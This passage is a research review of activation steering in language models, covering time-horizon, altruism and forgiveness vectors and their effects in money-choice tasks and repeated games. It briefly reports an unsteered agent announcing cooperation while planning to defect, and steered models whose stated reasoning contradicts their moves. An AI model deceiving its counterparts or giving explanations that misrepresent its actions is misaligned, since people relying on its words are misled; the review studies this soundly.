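A discount rate measures how much a later payoff counts. Planning also requires working out whether the payoff will arrive in time to be useful, which Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested separately. They offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000), and usually stated a time by which the outcome mattered. If that deadline is one, two or five years away, only the six-month option can pay out before it, so a model that accounts for the deadline should choose that option however patient it is.

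Each model answered 960 versions of the question, with different deadlines, rewards, labels and framings, and with the two options in both orders. The table shows how often four of the models chose the ten-year payment.

| Deadline | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 55% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 years | 82% | 50% | 0% | 1% |
| 5 years | 92% | 53% | 0% | 3% |
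| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At these three deadlines, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 almost always chose whichever option came first. This is a later version of the 4B model, and the one that Rios-Sialer and colleagues went on to steer. When the options were swapped, it chose the same option as before in at most 6% of cases. An experimenter who looked only at the average over the two orders would have mistaken this for guessing or a balanced preference.

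The older Qwen3-4B made a different mistake. With no deadline, it chose the ten-year payment 99% of the time, and it usually still chose that payment when the money would arrive eight years after the deadline. Its strong preference for the long term seems to have overridden the deadline. A steering vector that strengthened this preference could make the mistake more common, even as every measure of patience improved.

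In 95 to 100% of cases, the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini chose the payment that could arrive in time. The Claude models took the early payment for any deadline under ten years, which Rios-Sialer and colleagues attribute to a fixed rule rather than to working out which payment could arrive. The evidence doesn't show this, because the later payment arrives after exactly ten years and correct reasoning would produce the same cutoff. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also point out that the smaller Claude models became sensitive to the order of the options at deadlines of 20 and 50 years, but both payments arrive in time for those deadlines. Moving the later payment to three years would be a better test, because a model that reasons from the payment date should then switch at three years, while a model with a fixed rule should still switch at ten.

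The order of the options affects the choice even when there is no deadline. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the ten-year payment every time when it came second and 23% of the time when it came first. The 62% average mostly reflects a preference for the second option, though it looks like a mild preference for waiting. Any test of patience before and after steering should include both orders and report them separately.

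The deadline test has a counterpart in repeated games with a known last round. An agent that values the future but doesn't account for when the game ends may cooperate even in that round. This would be a planning mistake, but it would look like success on a chart of cooperation rates.

### Building a time-horizon vector

Mráz and Shenk used Qwen3-32B, a larger model with 64 layers, and turned off its option to reason before answering. They wrote 500 questions, each with a short-term and a long-term answer. For a question about planning a new initiative, the short-term answer was about what the team could deliver in the next 30 days, and the long-term answer about the position the team wanted in 10 years.

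They ran the model on each question followed by each answer and, at each layer, averaged the activations over the answer's tokens to get one vector per answer. Using 400 of the questions, they then subtracted the average vector for the short-term answers from the average for the long-term ones and scaled the result to length 1.

As an example with two entries instead of thousands, suppose the long-term answers average (4, 1) and the short-term answers average (1, −3). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the steering vector (0.6, 0.8). Because the steering vector has length 1, the steering strength equals the length of the vector added. A strength of 10 adds (6, 8), which has length 10.

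This method is simpler than the one used to build the CFC vector in the previous section, and the vector's sign is unambiguous because the difference points from short-term to long-term by construction. Mráz and Shenk added the vector at the last prompt token and at every token the model generated. They tried seven layers, from 24 to 48, and strengths from −128 to 128.

The model now had to choose between the two answers on the 100 held-out questions. Without steering, it chose the long-term answer 77% of the time. Steering at layer 44 raised this to 93% at the strongest positive setting and lowered it to 34% at the strongest negative one.

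These questions resemble the ones that produced the vector, so the shift could come from a bias toward a certain kind of answer. Long-term answers tend to be more abstract and systemic, and short-term ones more urgent and practical. Mráz and Shenk also wrote 300 questions without explicit time words, but these have the same problem. After a system failure, for example, the short-term answer is to contain the damage and the long-term answer is to redesign the architecture. A model biased toward thorough answers would choose the redesign.

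### The indifference multiplier

The money questions are a harder test because both options are plain sums, with nothing abstract or urgent about them. Each question was a choice between one amount now and another after a delay. Mráz and Shenk used eight ratios of the later amount to the immediate one (1, 1.01, 1.1, 1.5, 2, 5, 10 and 100), twelve delays from one hour to ten years, and eight scales for the amounts, for a total of 768 questions per setting.

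They summarised the answers as an indifference multiplier, which estimates how many times larger the later amount must be before the model is willing to wait. Suppose that, for a one-year delay, the model takes the money now when the later amount is up to 2 times as large and waits when it is at least 5 times as large. The switch lies somewhere between 2 and 5, and the method places it halfway on a logarithmic scale, at √(2 × 5), or about 3.16. The model would then be indifferent between $100 now and roughly $316 in a year.

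Real answers are less consistent. Suppose the model takes the money now in four of the eight questions at a ratio of 5, and otherwise behaves as before. On the logarithmic scale, the ratio of 5 covers the range from 3.16 to √(5 × 10), or 7.07. Half of the answers at that ratio were "now," so the multiplier moves halfway along that range on that scale, to about 4.73. A model that always takes the money now gets 100 and a model that always waits gets 1, because those are the limits of what the questions cover.

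These are the results over all twelve delays with the vector added at layer 40. The average is a geometric mean, which keeps one very large multiplier from dominating it.

| Steering strength | Average indifference multiplier | Share of answers choosing to wait |
|---|---|---|
| −128 (short-term) | 8.34 | 36.3% |
| 0 | 2.67 | 54.7% |
| +128 (long-term) | 1.12 | 80.4% |

The model typically chose $100 now unless the later payment was at least $267. Steering raised that threshold to $834 in one direction and lowered it to $112 in the other.

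Most of the change came at long delays. For money ten years away, the negatively steered model never waited, even for 100 times as much. Its multiplier was more than 56 times that of the positively steered model, which therefore accepted less than 1.8 times the immediate amount, a return of just under 6% a year. Even at the strongest long-term setting, the model still required more than a negligible return to wait ten years.

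The effect of steering depends on the vector's direction, not only its length. Because any large push might disturb a model's choices, Mráz and Shenk repeated the experiment with random vectors of the same length, at right angles to the real one. They measured how far steering moved the model by dividing the multiplier at −128 by the multiplier at +128. Depending on the layer, this ratio was between 4.55 and 14.46 for the real vector and between 0.39 and 1.69 for the random vectors. At some layers the random vectors had the opposite effect, giving a ratio below 1.

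The control can't show that the direction is purely about time. Mráz and Shenk acknowledge that it may also represent abstraction, urgency or strategic scope, and the money results suggest only that patience is one component. A stricter control would use a vector built from abstract and concrete answers with the same time horizon. If that vector shifted the money choices as much, "patience" would be the wrong name for what the original vector changes. Mráz and Shenk also didn't compare the vector with a prompt telling the model to think long-term, which would be much easier to use.

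### Does it improve planning?

Mráz and Shenk also tested the vector on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which a model must write a complete itinerary with transport, accommodation, meals and attractions for each day. They used 180 requests and added the vector at layer 40. Their main measure was the share of common-sense checks passed, pooled across all itineraries.

Moderate long-term steering raised the share of checks passed, while short-term steering and the strongest long-term steering lowered it. The gain is in partial credit. Without steering, almost no itinerary met all the requirements, and the pooled share can rise without any single itinerary becoming usable. It also doesn't show which checks improved. The steered model could, for instance, pass more checks by writing more thorough itineraries, without looking any further ahead.

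Running the deadline test on the same steered model would be useful. When the deadline is two years away, a vector that improves planning should leave the model choosing the six-month payment, while one that only makes distant rewards more attractive should push it toward the ten-year payment, which would arrive too late.

### Choosing a layer

A natural way to pick a layer is to train a probe, a simple classifier, on each layer's activations and choose the layer where it best distinguishes short-term from long-term answers. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which has 36 layers, Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that the best probe was at layer 26 and classified 99.2% of answers correctly.

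They took a direction from that layer and added it at each layer from 19 to 27. Steering worked best at layers 19 to 22. At a strength of 20, the score for favouring the long-term answer rose from 0.17 without steering to 0.72 at layer 19, but only to 0.40 at layer 26. The highest score was 1.39, at layer 22 with a strength of 50. The score is an average difference between log probabilities, so the gain of 1.22 means the odds of the long-term answer were about 3.4 times as high as without steering.

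The pattern also appeared in free text. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked the steered model 13 neutral questions, such as what a team facing a major challenge should focus on, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate the answers from −10 (short-term) to +10 (long-term). At layer 22 and a strength of 50, steering toward the long term raised the average rating by 2.2, and steering toward the short term lowered it by 4.0. At layer 26, the rating rose by 1.0 and fell by 0.1, respectively. They didn't check the ratings against human judgments, and the ratings partly depend on words like "resilient" and "immediate," so they're better evidence of a change in style than of a change in planning.

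One explanation for the gap between reading and steering is that the model has largely settled its choice by the later layers, so a probe can read it easily but a push comes too late to change it. This can't be a general rule, though, because the gap runs the other way in the larger model. In Qwen3-32B, the difference-of-means direction classified the held-back answers best at layer 24, but steering changed the choices most at layer 44. The best layer also depended on the task:

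| Layer | Shift in short-term/long-term choices (points) | Money multiplier at −128 | Money multiplier at +128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 23.9 | 8.48 | 1.63 |
| 28 | 25.3 | 10.95 | 1.46 |
| 32 | 37.6 | 15.20 | 1.10 |
| 36 | 37.5 | 12.08 | 1.12 |
| 40 | 28.0 | 7.84 | 1.18 |
| 44 | 59.4 | 10.08 | 2.36 |
| 48 | 25.7 | 15.11 | 2.09 |

The shift at each layer is the gap between the most effective positive and negative strengths. The multipliers come from a repeat of the experiment with some randomness in the answers, in which the unsteered model scored 3.22. Layer 44 gave by far the largest shift on questions like the ones that produced the vector, but the weakest long-term effect on money. Because the best layer for one task can be the worst for another, a builder who wants a patient negotiator should compare layers on a task close to negotiation.

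The token at which activations are recorded also matters. Rios-Sialer and colleagues first used a formatting token that was identical in every prompt. The probe still reached about 93% accuracy, but they described the steering vector as essentially noise. When they used the last token of the answer instead, accuracy rose to 99.2% and the vector became more than ten times as long. High probe accuracy alone therefore doesn't guarantee a good steering vector.

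### Choosing a strength

A steering strength is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the activations it acts on. In Qwen3-32B, the average length of the residual stream was 202 at layer 24 and 355 at layer 48. A push of 128 is 63% of the original length at layer 24 and 36% at layer 48, both very large. A push of 16 is less than 8% at every layer. Reporting strengths as percentages would make it easier to reuse a setting at another layer or in another model.

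Strong steering also damages the text. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 scored best at a strength of 50 but became incoherent at 60, so the best-scoring setting may leave almost no margin. Qwen3-32B tolerated stronger steering, but the strongest long-term setting hurt its travel planning. At layer 44, that setting also left about 12% of answers with no clear choice that Mráz and Shenk's software could find, up from 7% without steering.

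An agent in a repeated game may be more exposed to this than a model answering one question, because the agent's earlier text often becomes part of its next prompt. A sensible procedure is to start with a push of a few percent and increase it until the money choices change, checking at each step an unrelated ability, such as stating the rules of the game correctly.

### Why steering vectors sometimes fail

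Steering can shift a model's answers in the intended direction on average while shifting many individual answers the other way. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens in Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023. The study made difference-of-means vectors for 36 behaviours, using multiple-choice questions about an assistant's personality and attitudes. Steering made the intended answer less likely for about a third of the test questions. The share ranged from 3% for the easiest behaviour to 50% for the hardest.

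One of the 36 datasets concerns short-sighted reward. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis on the same model and datasets, gives a sample item that offers $10 now or $100 after a week. The thesis also reports that Nina Panickssery and colleagues, who introduced the form of the method it uses, found meaningful average effects on seven behaviours, including short-sighted reward and coordination with other AIs. Steering can have such an average effect and still fail in many individual cases. Braun and colleagues give no separate failure rate for either behaviour in their text, so the range of 3 to 50% is the best guide to what a builder might find.

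Two properties of the training examples predicted how well steering worked. The first is how closely the examples' difference vectors align. Each difference vector is the activation for one answer to a question minus the activation for the other, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. If two differences are (2, 1) and (2, −1), their average is (2, 0), which points in roughly the same direction as both. If they are (0.5, 3) and (0.5, −3), their average is (0.5, 0), which points in a very different direction from either. Behaviours whose difference vectors aligned more closely were easier to steer and had fewer reversals.

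The second property is how well the two sets of answers separate along the steering vector. Braun and colleagues divided the distance between the two averages by the typical spread within each set. If the averages are 2 apart and the spread is 0.5, the result is 4 and the sets hardly overlap. If the spread is 2, the result is 1 and they overlap heavily. A builder can compute both numbers from the training examples and use them to reject a poor vector before steering anything.

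Rewording the training prompts didn't solve the problem. Braun and colleagues tried seven formats, with and without instructions and worked examples, and none was clearly better than the others, even though the resulting vectors often pointed in quite different directions. There may be no single correct vector for a behaviour, so two teams that both steer "patience" could be changing the model in different ways.

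According to Braun, Daniel Tan and colleagues traced some of the unreliability to models favouring a particular answer token, such as "A" over "B." They also found that vectors had weaker effects when the prompt contained additional instructions for or against the behaviour. Prompts for game-playing agents are full of instructions about maximising reward, so a vector that works on a bare question about money may do much less there.

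Time horizon may be hard to steer with a fixed vector. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 represents time horizons in order, from seconds to centuries, but the direction of this ordering reverses between parts of the prompt. The direction becomes stable only where the user's message ends and the answer begins. A vector added throughout a long prompt could therefore push toward the long term in one place and the short term in another. Mráz and Shenk avoided most of this risk by steering only from the last token of the prompt onward.

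### From money to games

Neither time-preference study put a steered model in a game with another agent, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues list agentic settings as future work. The researchers who built the CFC vector tested it in games but did not measure its effect on patience. None of these experiments therefore shows that steering made a model cooperate by making it more patient.

Varying the chance of another round in a repeated prisoner's dilemma would test that link. With a grim-trigger partner, patience can make cooperation worthwhile if that chance is 0.8, but not if it is 0.4. A vector that changes only patience should therefore affect cooperation at 0.8 but not at 0.4. If cooperation rises in both games, the vector has probably changed the agent's generosity or its expectations, regardless of how the agent answers the money questions.

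The experimenter would need to specify when each round takes place, because a model that is already patient enough to cooperate in daily rounds has no room to improve. With rounds a year apart, steering in either direction could move the agent above or below the level of patience needed for cooperation. Short-term steering may give the clearer result, because making the agent impatient should end its cooperation with a grim-trigger partner if it cooperates because it values later rounds, but not if it cooperates out of kindness or habit.

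## Steering altruism, forgiveness and good faith

A time-horizon vector targets d, the weight an agent puts on later rounds. Other researchers have tried to change w, the weight on the partner's points, or what the agent expects its partner to do. Since w matters even in a one-round game, a single choice can reveal a change in it, and most of these experiments measure only that. They can show that a model has become more generous, but not whether it would stay generous toward a partner who takes advantage of it.

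### An altruism vector

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built a vector for altruism in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model with 28 layers. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write 50 moral dilemmas on topics such as charitable giving and helping coworkers. They then collected answers to each dilemma under five instructions to be altruistic and five to be self-interested, 500 answers in all. GPT-4.1-mini rated each answer for altruism from 0 to 100, and Sun and Zhang kept only the pairs in which the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the self-interested one scored less.

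The vector is the average difference between the two kinds of answer at layer 20. Sun and Zhang did not scale it to length 1, so a steering strength of 3 adds three times the average difference.

The clearest result comes from the dictator game, in which the model receives $100 and decides how much to give another agent, who has no say. A selfish player has no reason to share, however patient or trusting it is. Without steering, the model gave $15 on average, and with steering at a strength of 3 it gave $55.

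A higher w doesn't fully explain the $55 average. An agent that values each of the other's dollars w times as much as its own should give nothing when w is below 1 and everything when w is above 1. The average could come from a mixture of these extremes, or from a preference for roughly even splits.

The vector also raised the model's offers in the ultimatum game, where the other agent can reject the split and leave both with nothing. This result is weaker evidence of altruism, because a selfish player who fears rejection will also offer more.

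Negative steering worked poorly. It made the model slightly more selfish down to a strength of −2, but beyond that, offers in the dictator and ultimatum games rose again. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may be a separate direction inside the model rather than the opposite of altruism. Reversing an altruism vector may therefore not give a builder a selfish opponent for testing.

Steering changed the model's language as well as its choices. The word "kind" appeared 1.1 times per answer at a strength of 3 and almost never without steering. At −3, the stated reasoning was based on payoffs and the lack of future consequences. At the most extreme strengths, the reasoning sometimes didn't match the choice, and the model occasionally switched between English and Chinese.

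### Sounding forgiving while acting less so

Forgiveness can end a feud between agents that retaliate. Sun and Zhang used the same procedure to build a forgiveness vector from answers that favoured second chances over grudges. They tested it on eight scenarios, most of which involved an agent that had behaved badly before. GPT-4.1-mini rated how forgiving each answer was, and they recorded the actual choice separately.

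Positive steering raised the forgiveness ratings in every game. But in three kinds of game, the choices became less forgiving:

- In the trust game, the model can invest up to $100 with a partner that returned nothing last time. The investment triples, and the partner decides how much to send back.
- In the punishment game, another agent has taken an extra $15 from a pool meant for equal sharing. The model can pay $5 to make that agent lose $15.
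- In the partner-choice game, the model chooses between an agent that returned a fair share in eight of its last ten games and one that did so in two. It then decides how much to invest.

Sun and Zhang read the trust-game answers to find out why. At high steering strengths, the model wrote about rebuilding confidence step by step and sent around $30 as a measured sign of trust. The unsteered model more often expressed sympathy for the partner's difficulties and pointed to the possible gains from investing.

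Sending $30 to a partner that kept everything last time may be sensible, and a forgiving person might do the same. The result in the punishment game is harder to explain, because steering toward forgiveness moved the model toward paying to punish, even though letting the matter go was both more forgiving and cheaper.

The way Sun and Zhang built the vector may have contributed. They told the model what its responses should emphasise, used GPT-4.1-mini to select the answers that sounded most like the trait, and used the same judge to rate the steered model. This procedure selected for forgiving language rather than forgiving moves. Sun and Zhang acknowledge the possible circularity. One remedy would be to build the vector from choices, for example by contrasting activations just before a model resumes cooperation with those just before it retaliates.

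The altruism vector had a milder form of the problem. In a game where the model had earlier cost another agent $100 and could now compensate that agent, raising the vector's strength from 0 to 5 tripled the altruism rating but increased the payment by only 50%.

A builder should therefore judge an agent's forgiveness by its moves. A reviewer who reads only the agent's explanations could approve a version that punishes more often than the original. If the agent can also send messages, a partner might take warm words as a promise and then receive less than expected.

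The three prisoner's dilemma scenarios also provide little evidence about lasting forgiveness. In one, the model reads that its partner cooperated for three rounds and then defected, and the model then chooses its next move. Sun and Zhang describe all their games as one-shot. A model that cooperates after one defection in a written history might retaliate after a second, or keep cooperating with a partner that never stops defecting.

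### What the model expects of others

Sun and Zhang also built vectors for expectations about other people. For expected altruism, they contrasted answers that assumed generosity from other people with answers that assumed selfishness. They made a similar vector for expected forgiveness. They then rewrote the games so that the model had to predict what the other agent would do, such as how much that agent would give in a dictator game.

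The expectation vectors shifted these predictions more, and more reliably in the intended direction, than the vectors for the model's own altruism and forgiveness. The model therefore seems to represent its own generosity and its expectation of others' generosity at least partly separately, so a builder may be able to adjust one with less effect on the other.

The comparison covers only predictions, so it does not show how expecting generosity affects the model's own moves. In theory, the effect depends on the game. A selfish investor in the trust game should invest more if it expects a good return, but a selfish player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma should defect if it expects unconditional generosity.

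Expecting forgiveness raises the same difficulty. A selfish agent has a reason to cooperate only if it expects others to cooperate only when it does. A vector for that expectation would need different training texts, such as answers in which people respond to how others treat them and answers in which they behave the same way regardless.

### From dividing money to other games

A vector that raises giving in the dictator game might have changed the model's general concern for others, or only the way it answers questions about dividing $100. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, tested this by building a vector from one game and using it in others. They worked with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and built the vector from sparse-autoencoder features:

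1. They gave the model two dictator-game prompts that differed in one word, calling it either a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. It gave away 49.1% of the money under the first and 22.1% under the second. With neither word, it gave 46.4%.
2. At each layer, they subtracted the activation for the selfish prompt from the activation for the generous one, and measured how strongly each feature's direction aligned with the difference.
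3. They repeated this for eight reworded pairs with other amounts and adjectives, and kept only features that pointed the same way every time. The 2,048 strongest make up about 0.02% of all the features.
4. They narrowed the set to 655 features that were relatively more active either on quick judgments, such as the sentiment of a sentence, or on problems that need several steps of reasoning.
5. They multiplied each feature's direction by the change in its activation between the two prompts, and added up the results at each layer.

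Suppose a layer has two such features, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their activations are 3 and 1 under the generous prompt, and 1 and 2 under the selfish one. Subtracting the selfish activations from the generous ones gives 2 and −1, so the steering vector is (2, −1).

Zhang and colleagues calculated the model's choice from its next-token probabilities, without letting it give an explanation. They took the ten most likely tokens, kept those that were valid amounts, and averaged them, weighted by probability. If 50 has a probability of 0.6, 0 has 0.2, 30 has 0.1 and the rest are not numbers, the average is 33/0.9, or about 37. This avoids mistaking generous language for a generous choice. But it measures the model's immediate answer, and an agent that reasons before it moves may choose differently.

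In the trust game, the unsteered model invested 16.4% of its money on average. A steering strength of 1 raised this to 43.2%, and a strength of −1 lowered it to 2.8%. Negative steering was much more effective than in Sun and Zhang's experiments, though the two teams used different models and methods.

Positive steering with the vector also raised contributions in a four-player public goods game, and negative steering lowered them. Each player has $20 and receives half of everything the group contributes. A contributed dollar returns 50 cents to the contributor and gives the other three players $1.50 between them, so an agent should contribute if it values a dollar of theirs at more than a third of a dollar of its own. Zhang and colleagues show the full distributions but don't state the averages, so the size of the effect is less clear than its direction.

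### Generosity or even splits?

In the ultimatum game, positive steering raised the minimum offer the model would accept as the responder, which suggests that "altruism" isn't quite the right name for this vector. A pure altruist should become more willing to accept low offers, because rejecting $10 out of $100 would also cost the other player $90. A preference for even splits explains both the larger gifts and the higher minimum. In repeated play, that preference might protect an agent from exploitation better than pure generosity would, because the agent refuses bad deals.

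The features fit this explanation. Many of those related to strategy favour output words such as "zero," "split" and "equal." Zhang and colleagues also swapped the activations of different groups of features between the generous and selfish prompts. Giving under the generous prompt fell by 10.3 percentage points when the features linked to multi-step reasoning were given their activations from the selfish prompt. It fell by 1.0 points when the same was done to features linked to quick judgments, and by 0.6 for a random set of unclassified features. Swapping features for positive or negative sentiment had little effect. If the same is true of Qwen, it would help explain how Sun and Zhang's vectors could make the model's language much warmer without changing its choices to match.

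As a placebo test, Zhang and colleagues applied the vector to three short numerical puzzles, such as finding the price of a ball when a bat and a ball cost $12 together and the bat costs $10 more. The answers hardly changed, so the vector does not push all numbers up or down. But none of the puzzles involves splitting anything, so the test cannot rule out a general preference for even splits.

Two other tasks are more relevant because they ask the model to divide $100 with nobody else involved. In the time-preference task, each dollar invested returns $1.10 after a year, and any money not invested is available today. In the risk task, each dollar invested has an equal chance of doubling or disappearing. Zhang and colleagues plot the steered answers for both tasks, but their text doesn't give the direction or size of any change.

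The time-preference result matters for distinguishing patience from altruism. If the generosity vector also makes the model invest more, a rise in cooperation could come from either property. If the vector moves investments toward $50 from both above and below, it has more to do with dividing money evenly than with generosity or patience.

### One feature at a time

A single sparse-autoencoder feature can also serve as a steering vector. Chojnacki (2025), in *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, searched thousands of features for ones that affect choices in a prisoner's dilemma, in which two partners each choose between a green and a blue investment project. Each partner earns $5 if both choose green (cooperation) and $3 if both choose blue (defection). If only one chooses blue, that partner earns $7 and the other earns nothing.

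Chojnacki gave the model the results of three rounds in the prompt, instead of having it play the game, and recorded the probability that it would choose blue next. Each round can end in four ways, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible histories, and the reported defection rate is the average over all of them.

The autoencoder for Gemma-2B has 16,384 features. Chojnacki kept the 2,339 that were active somewhere in the prompt and steered with each in both directions, which took almost 300,000 predictions. A similar search covered two other models, including LLaMA3-8B. The table shows the average defection rates for some features.

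| Feature | Model | Feature added | Feature subtracted | No steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice | Gemma-2B | 22% | 69% | 55% |
| The word "green" | Gemma-2B | 23% | 95% | 55% |
| The word "blue" | Gemma-2B | 80% | 4% | 55% |
| Good or bad faith | LLaMA3-8B | 47% or 75% | 75% or 47% | 70% |

Adding the "sacrifice" feature lowered defection by 33 points compared with the unsteered model. Adding the feature for the word "green", which was the cooperative choice, lowered it almost as much. The "sacrifice" feature might therefore work partly by making the word "green" more likely. Swapping the colours would help to settle this, because a feature that changes the model's motives should still reduce defection when blue is the cooperative choice.

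The label "sacrifice" is also only approximate, since the feature responds to text about hope, victims and opposition to violence too. A "trust" feature sounds just as relevant, but steering it in either direction left the defection rate between 47% and 50%, so a builder can't choose a feature by its label alone.

Chojnacki considers the "good-faith negotiation" feature the most promising because it seems to have a single meaning and its effect grows fairly steadily with steering strength. But the paper is inconsistent about the direction of the effect. The main text reports 47% defection when the feature is added and 75% when it is subtracted, while the appendix reports the reverse. The feature responds to both "good faith" and "bad faith," so its name doesn't show which version is correct, and anyone who reuses it would need to test both signs.

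The paper's headline figure, a drop of 28 percentage points, is the gap between the two directions. The unsteered model defected about 70% of the time, and the better direction lowered that rate by about 23 points.

The average defection rate over all histories is also a poor target for an agent that will play many rounds. The partner's last move is a defection in half of the 64 histories, so a tit-for-tat player would defect in 50% of them. The partner cooperates in all three rounds in eight histories, so a grim-trigger player would defect in the other 56, or 87.5%. By this measure, both look worse than the model with the "sacrifice" feature, which defects in 22%, and an agent that always cooperates gets a perfect score. Conditional cooperation is better measured by the difference between the agent's defection rate after its partner defects and its rate after its partner cooperates.

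A single prediction also doesn't show how a whole game would develop. Chojnacki also ran games of up to 50 rounds between an unsteered Mixtral 8x7B and partners that played randomly. When the partner always cooperated, the model defected in about 20% of rounds in some games and about 80% in others, even though the prompt was the same and its answers were only slightly random. A steered model could also settle into different patterns in different games, and an average over supplied histories would not show this.

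### Agreeable agents in ten-round games

In *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*, Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025) tested steered agents in ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. They steered Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-2407, a 12-billion-parameter model, on each of the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. For each trait, they compared prompts stating that the model's personality was "100%" or "0%" that trait, and used the first principal component of the differences as the steering vector.

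The agents tried to minimise their years in prison. Each served one year if both cooperated and three if both defected. If only one defected, it went free and the other served five. The agents saw a summary of all earlier rounds but were not told how many rounds there would be.

Against scripted opponents, the agreeableness vector had the largest effects. The table gives the median rates.

| Measure | Unsteered | Steered toward agreeableness |
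|---|---|---|
| Cooperating with an opponent that always defects (exploitability) | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Cooperating after a random opponent stops defecting (forgiveness) | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Defecting after a random opponent defects (retaliation) | 1.00 | 0.25 |

This vector made the agent's moves more forgiving, which Sun and Zhang's forgiveness vector did not, but a selfish opponent could exploit the agent. Cooperating with a defector adds two years to the agent's sentence for that round. Over ten rounds against an opponent that always defects, an agent that also always defects would serve 30 years, and the agreeable agent, cooperating at a rate of 0.44, would serve roughly nine more.

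Steering an agent to be agreeable also changes its opponent's incentives. An opponent that always defects serves three years per round against the unsteered agent but only about 1.7 against the agreeable one, because it goes free 44% of the time. It would serve one year per round under mutual cooperation, so steady cooperation is still better for it than constant defection, though by a smaller margin. Occasional defection is more tempting, since the agreeable agent retaliates only about a quarter of the time.

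Ong and colleagues then let the players announce a move before each round. The unsteered agent's announcement differed from its move in 70% of cases. In one published answer, it announced cooperation while planning to defect. Steering toward agreeableness lowered the median mismatch rate to 0% with an altruistic opponent and 10% with a selfish one, and steering toward conscientiousness lowered it to 10% and 20%. The lower rates may not reflect honesty as a separate trait, since an agent that always announces cooperation and always cooperates never lies.

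An agent's stated reasoning could still contradict its choice. In one published answer, an agreeable agent whose opponent had just betrayed it wrote that it should be cautious and put its own well-being first, but then cooperated. Sun and Zhang found the opposite mismatch, in which forgiving words accompanied cautious choices.

Finally, Ong and colleagues had pairs of steered agents play each other, again with announcements. Two agreeable agents served 60% fewer years in total than two unsteered agents. A pair serves 20 years if both agents cooperate in all ten rounds and 60 if both always defect, so a 60% reduction is possible only if the unsteered pair served at least 50 years and the agreeable pair at most 24. The agreeable agents must therefore have cooperated with each other in nearly nine rounds out of ten on average, and the unsteered agents in at most a quarter of rounds.

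Across all pairings, agreeable and conscientious agents produced the best joint results but did worst individually, measured by the difference between their own prison time and their partner's. As with the mixed groups in the apple game, this comparison doesn't show what an owner would gain by removing the vector.

Conscientiousness is partly a patience trait because it includes keeping long-range goals. One conscientious agent wrote that it would always cooperate because this was best in the long run, "even if Prisoner B consistently defects." This is a planning mistake, because patience gives no reason to cooperate with a player who always defects.

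### Learning the vector from play

All the vectors so far come from descriptions of a trait or from single choices. Huh and Mohapatra instead learn how to steer from records of agents interacting, in *Steering LLMs for Multi-agent Decision-making using Representation Learning* (ICLR 2026 workshop). They aim to separate the hidden factors that drive the interaction and keep the estimates of those factors consistent over time, without changing the model's weights.

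In principle, this could avoid the gap between forgiving language and forgiving moves, because the training data include the agents' actions. Huh and Mohapatra report consistent improvements in social and strategic performance for several families of open models on γ-Bench, a set of cooperative, competitive and mixed games. Improvement across these games doesn't necessarily mean more cooperation, because playing a competitive game well may mean beating the other players.

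None of these experiments shows that a steering vector works better in repeated play than a well-written prompt. A small hackathon project, *Can we find meaningful safety-relevant internal representations?*, compared feature steering with prompting in games of up to 50 rounds between two Llama-3.3-70B agents. Steering generally looked stronger, but the agents' prompts already assigned them a strategy, such as always cooperating, and the participants drew no firm conclusion.

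The last column of the table separates games between agents from single choices and games against scripted opponents.

| Study | Trait | Model | Method | Setting | Effect | Did agents play each other over several rounds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and Zhang | Altruism | Qwen2.5-7B | Difference of means | Dictator game | Giving rose from $15 to $55 | No |
| Sun and Zhang | Forgiveness | Qwen2.5-7B | Difference of means | Choices after a supplied history of bad behaviour | Answers sounded more forgiving; some choices became less so | No |
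| Sun and Zhang | Expectations of others | Qwen2.5-7B | Difference of means | Predicting another agent's choice | Predictions shifted more than with vectors for the model's own traits | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Generosity, or even splits | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 655 combined features | Trust game | Investment went from 16.4% to 43.2%, or down to 2.8% | No |
| Chojnacki | Sacrifice | Gemma-2B | Single feature | One move after each of 64 supplied histories | 22% defection when added, 69% when subtracted | No |
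| Chojnacki | Good or bad faith | LLaMA3-8B | Single feature | One move after each of 64 supplied histories | 47% defection in one direction, 75% in the other; sign unclear | No |
| Ong and colleagues | Agreeableness | Mistral-Nemo | First principal component | Ten rounds against scripted opponents | Exploitability rose from 0.00 to 0.44 | No, the opponents were scripted |
| Ong and colleagues | Agreeableness in both agents | Mistral-Nemo | First principal component | Ten rounds with announcements | 60% fewer years in prison between them | Yes |
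| Huh and Mohapatra | Factors learned from interaction | Several open models | Learned from records of play | γ-Bench | Better social and strategic performance | Not specified in the abstract |

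## Testing an agent against fixed opponents and reworded games

Ong and colleagues found that steering an agent toward agreeableness made it more cooperative but also easier to exploit. They could see this only because they had the agent play a scripted defector. Fixed opponents are a good first test for any altered agent. If two versions of an agent perform differently against the same script, the difference comes from the agents or from chance, and more runs make chance a less likely explanation.

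A second set of tests changes only the wording of the game. If an agent cooperates when its instructions come as a paragraph but not when they come as a list, a good score on one version is weak evidence that it will cooperate on others.

### What a cooperation rate hides

These are the totals over ten rounds with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, without discounting.

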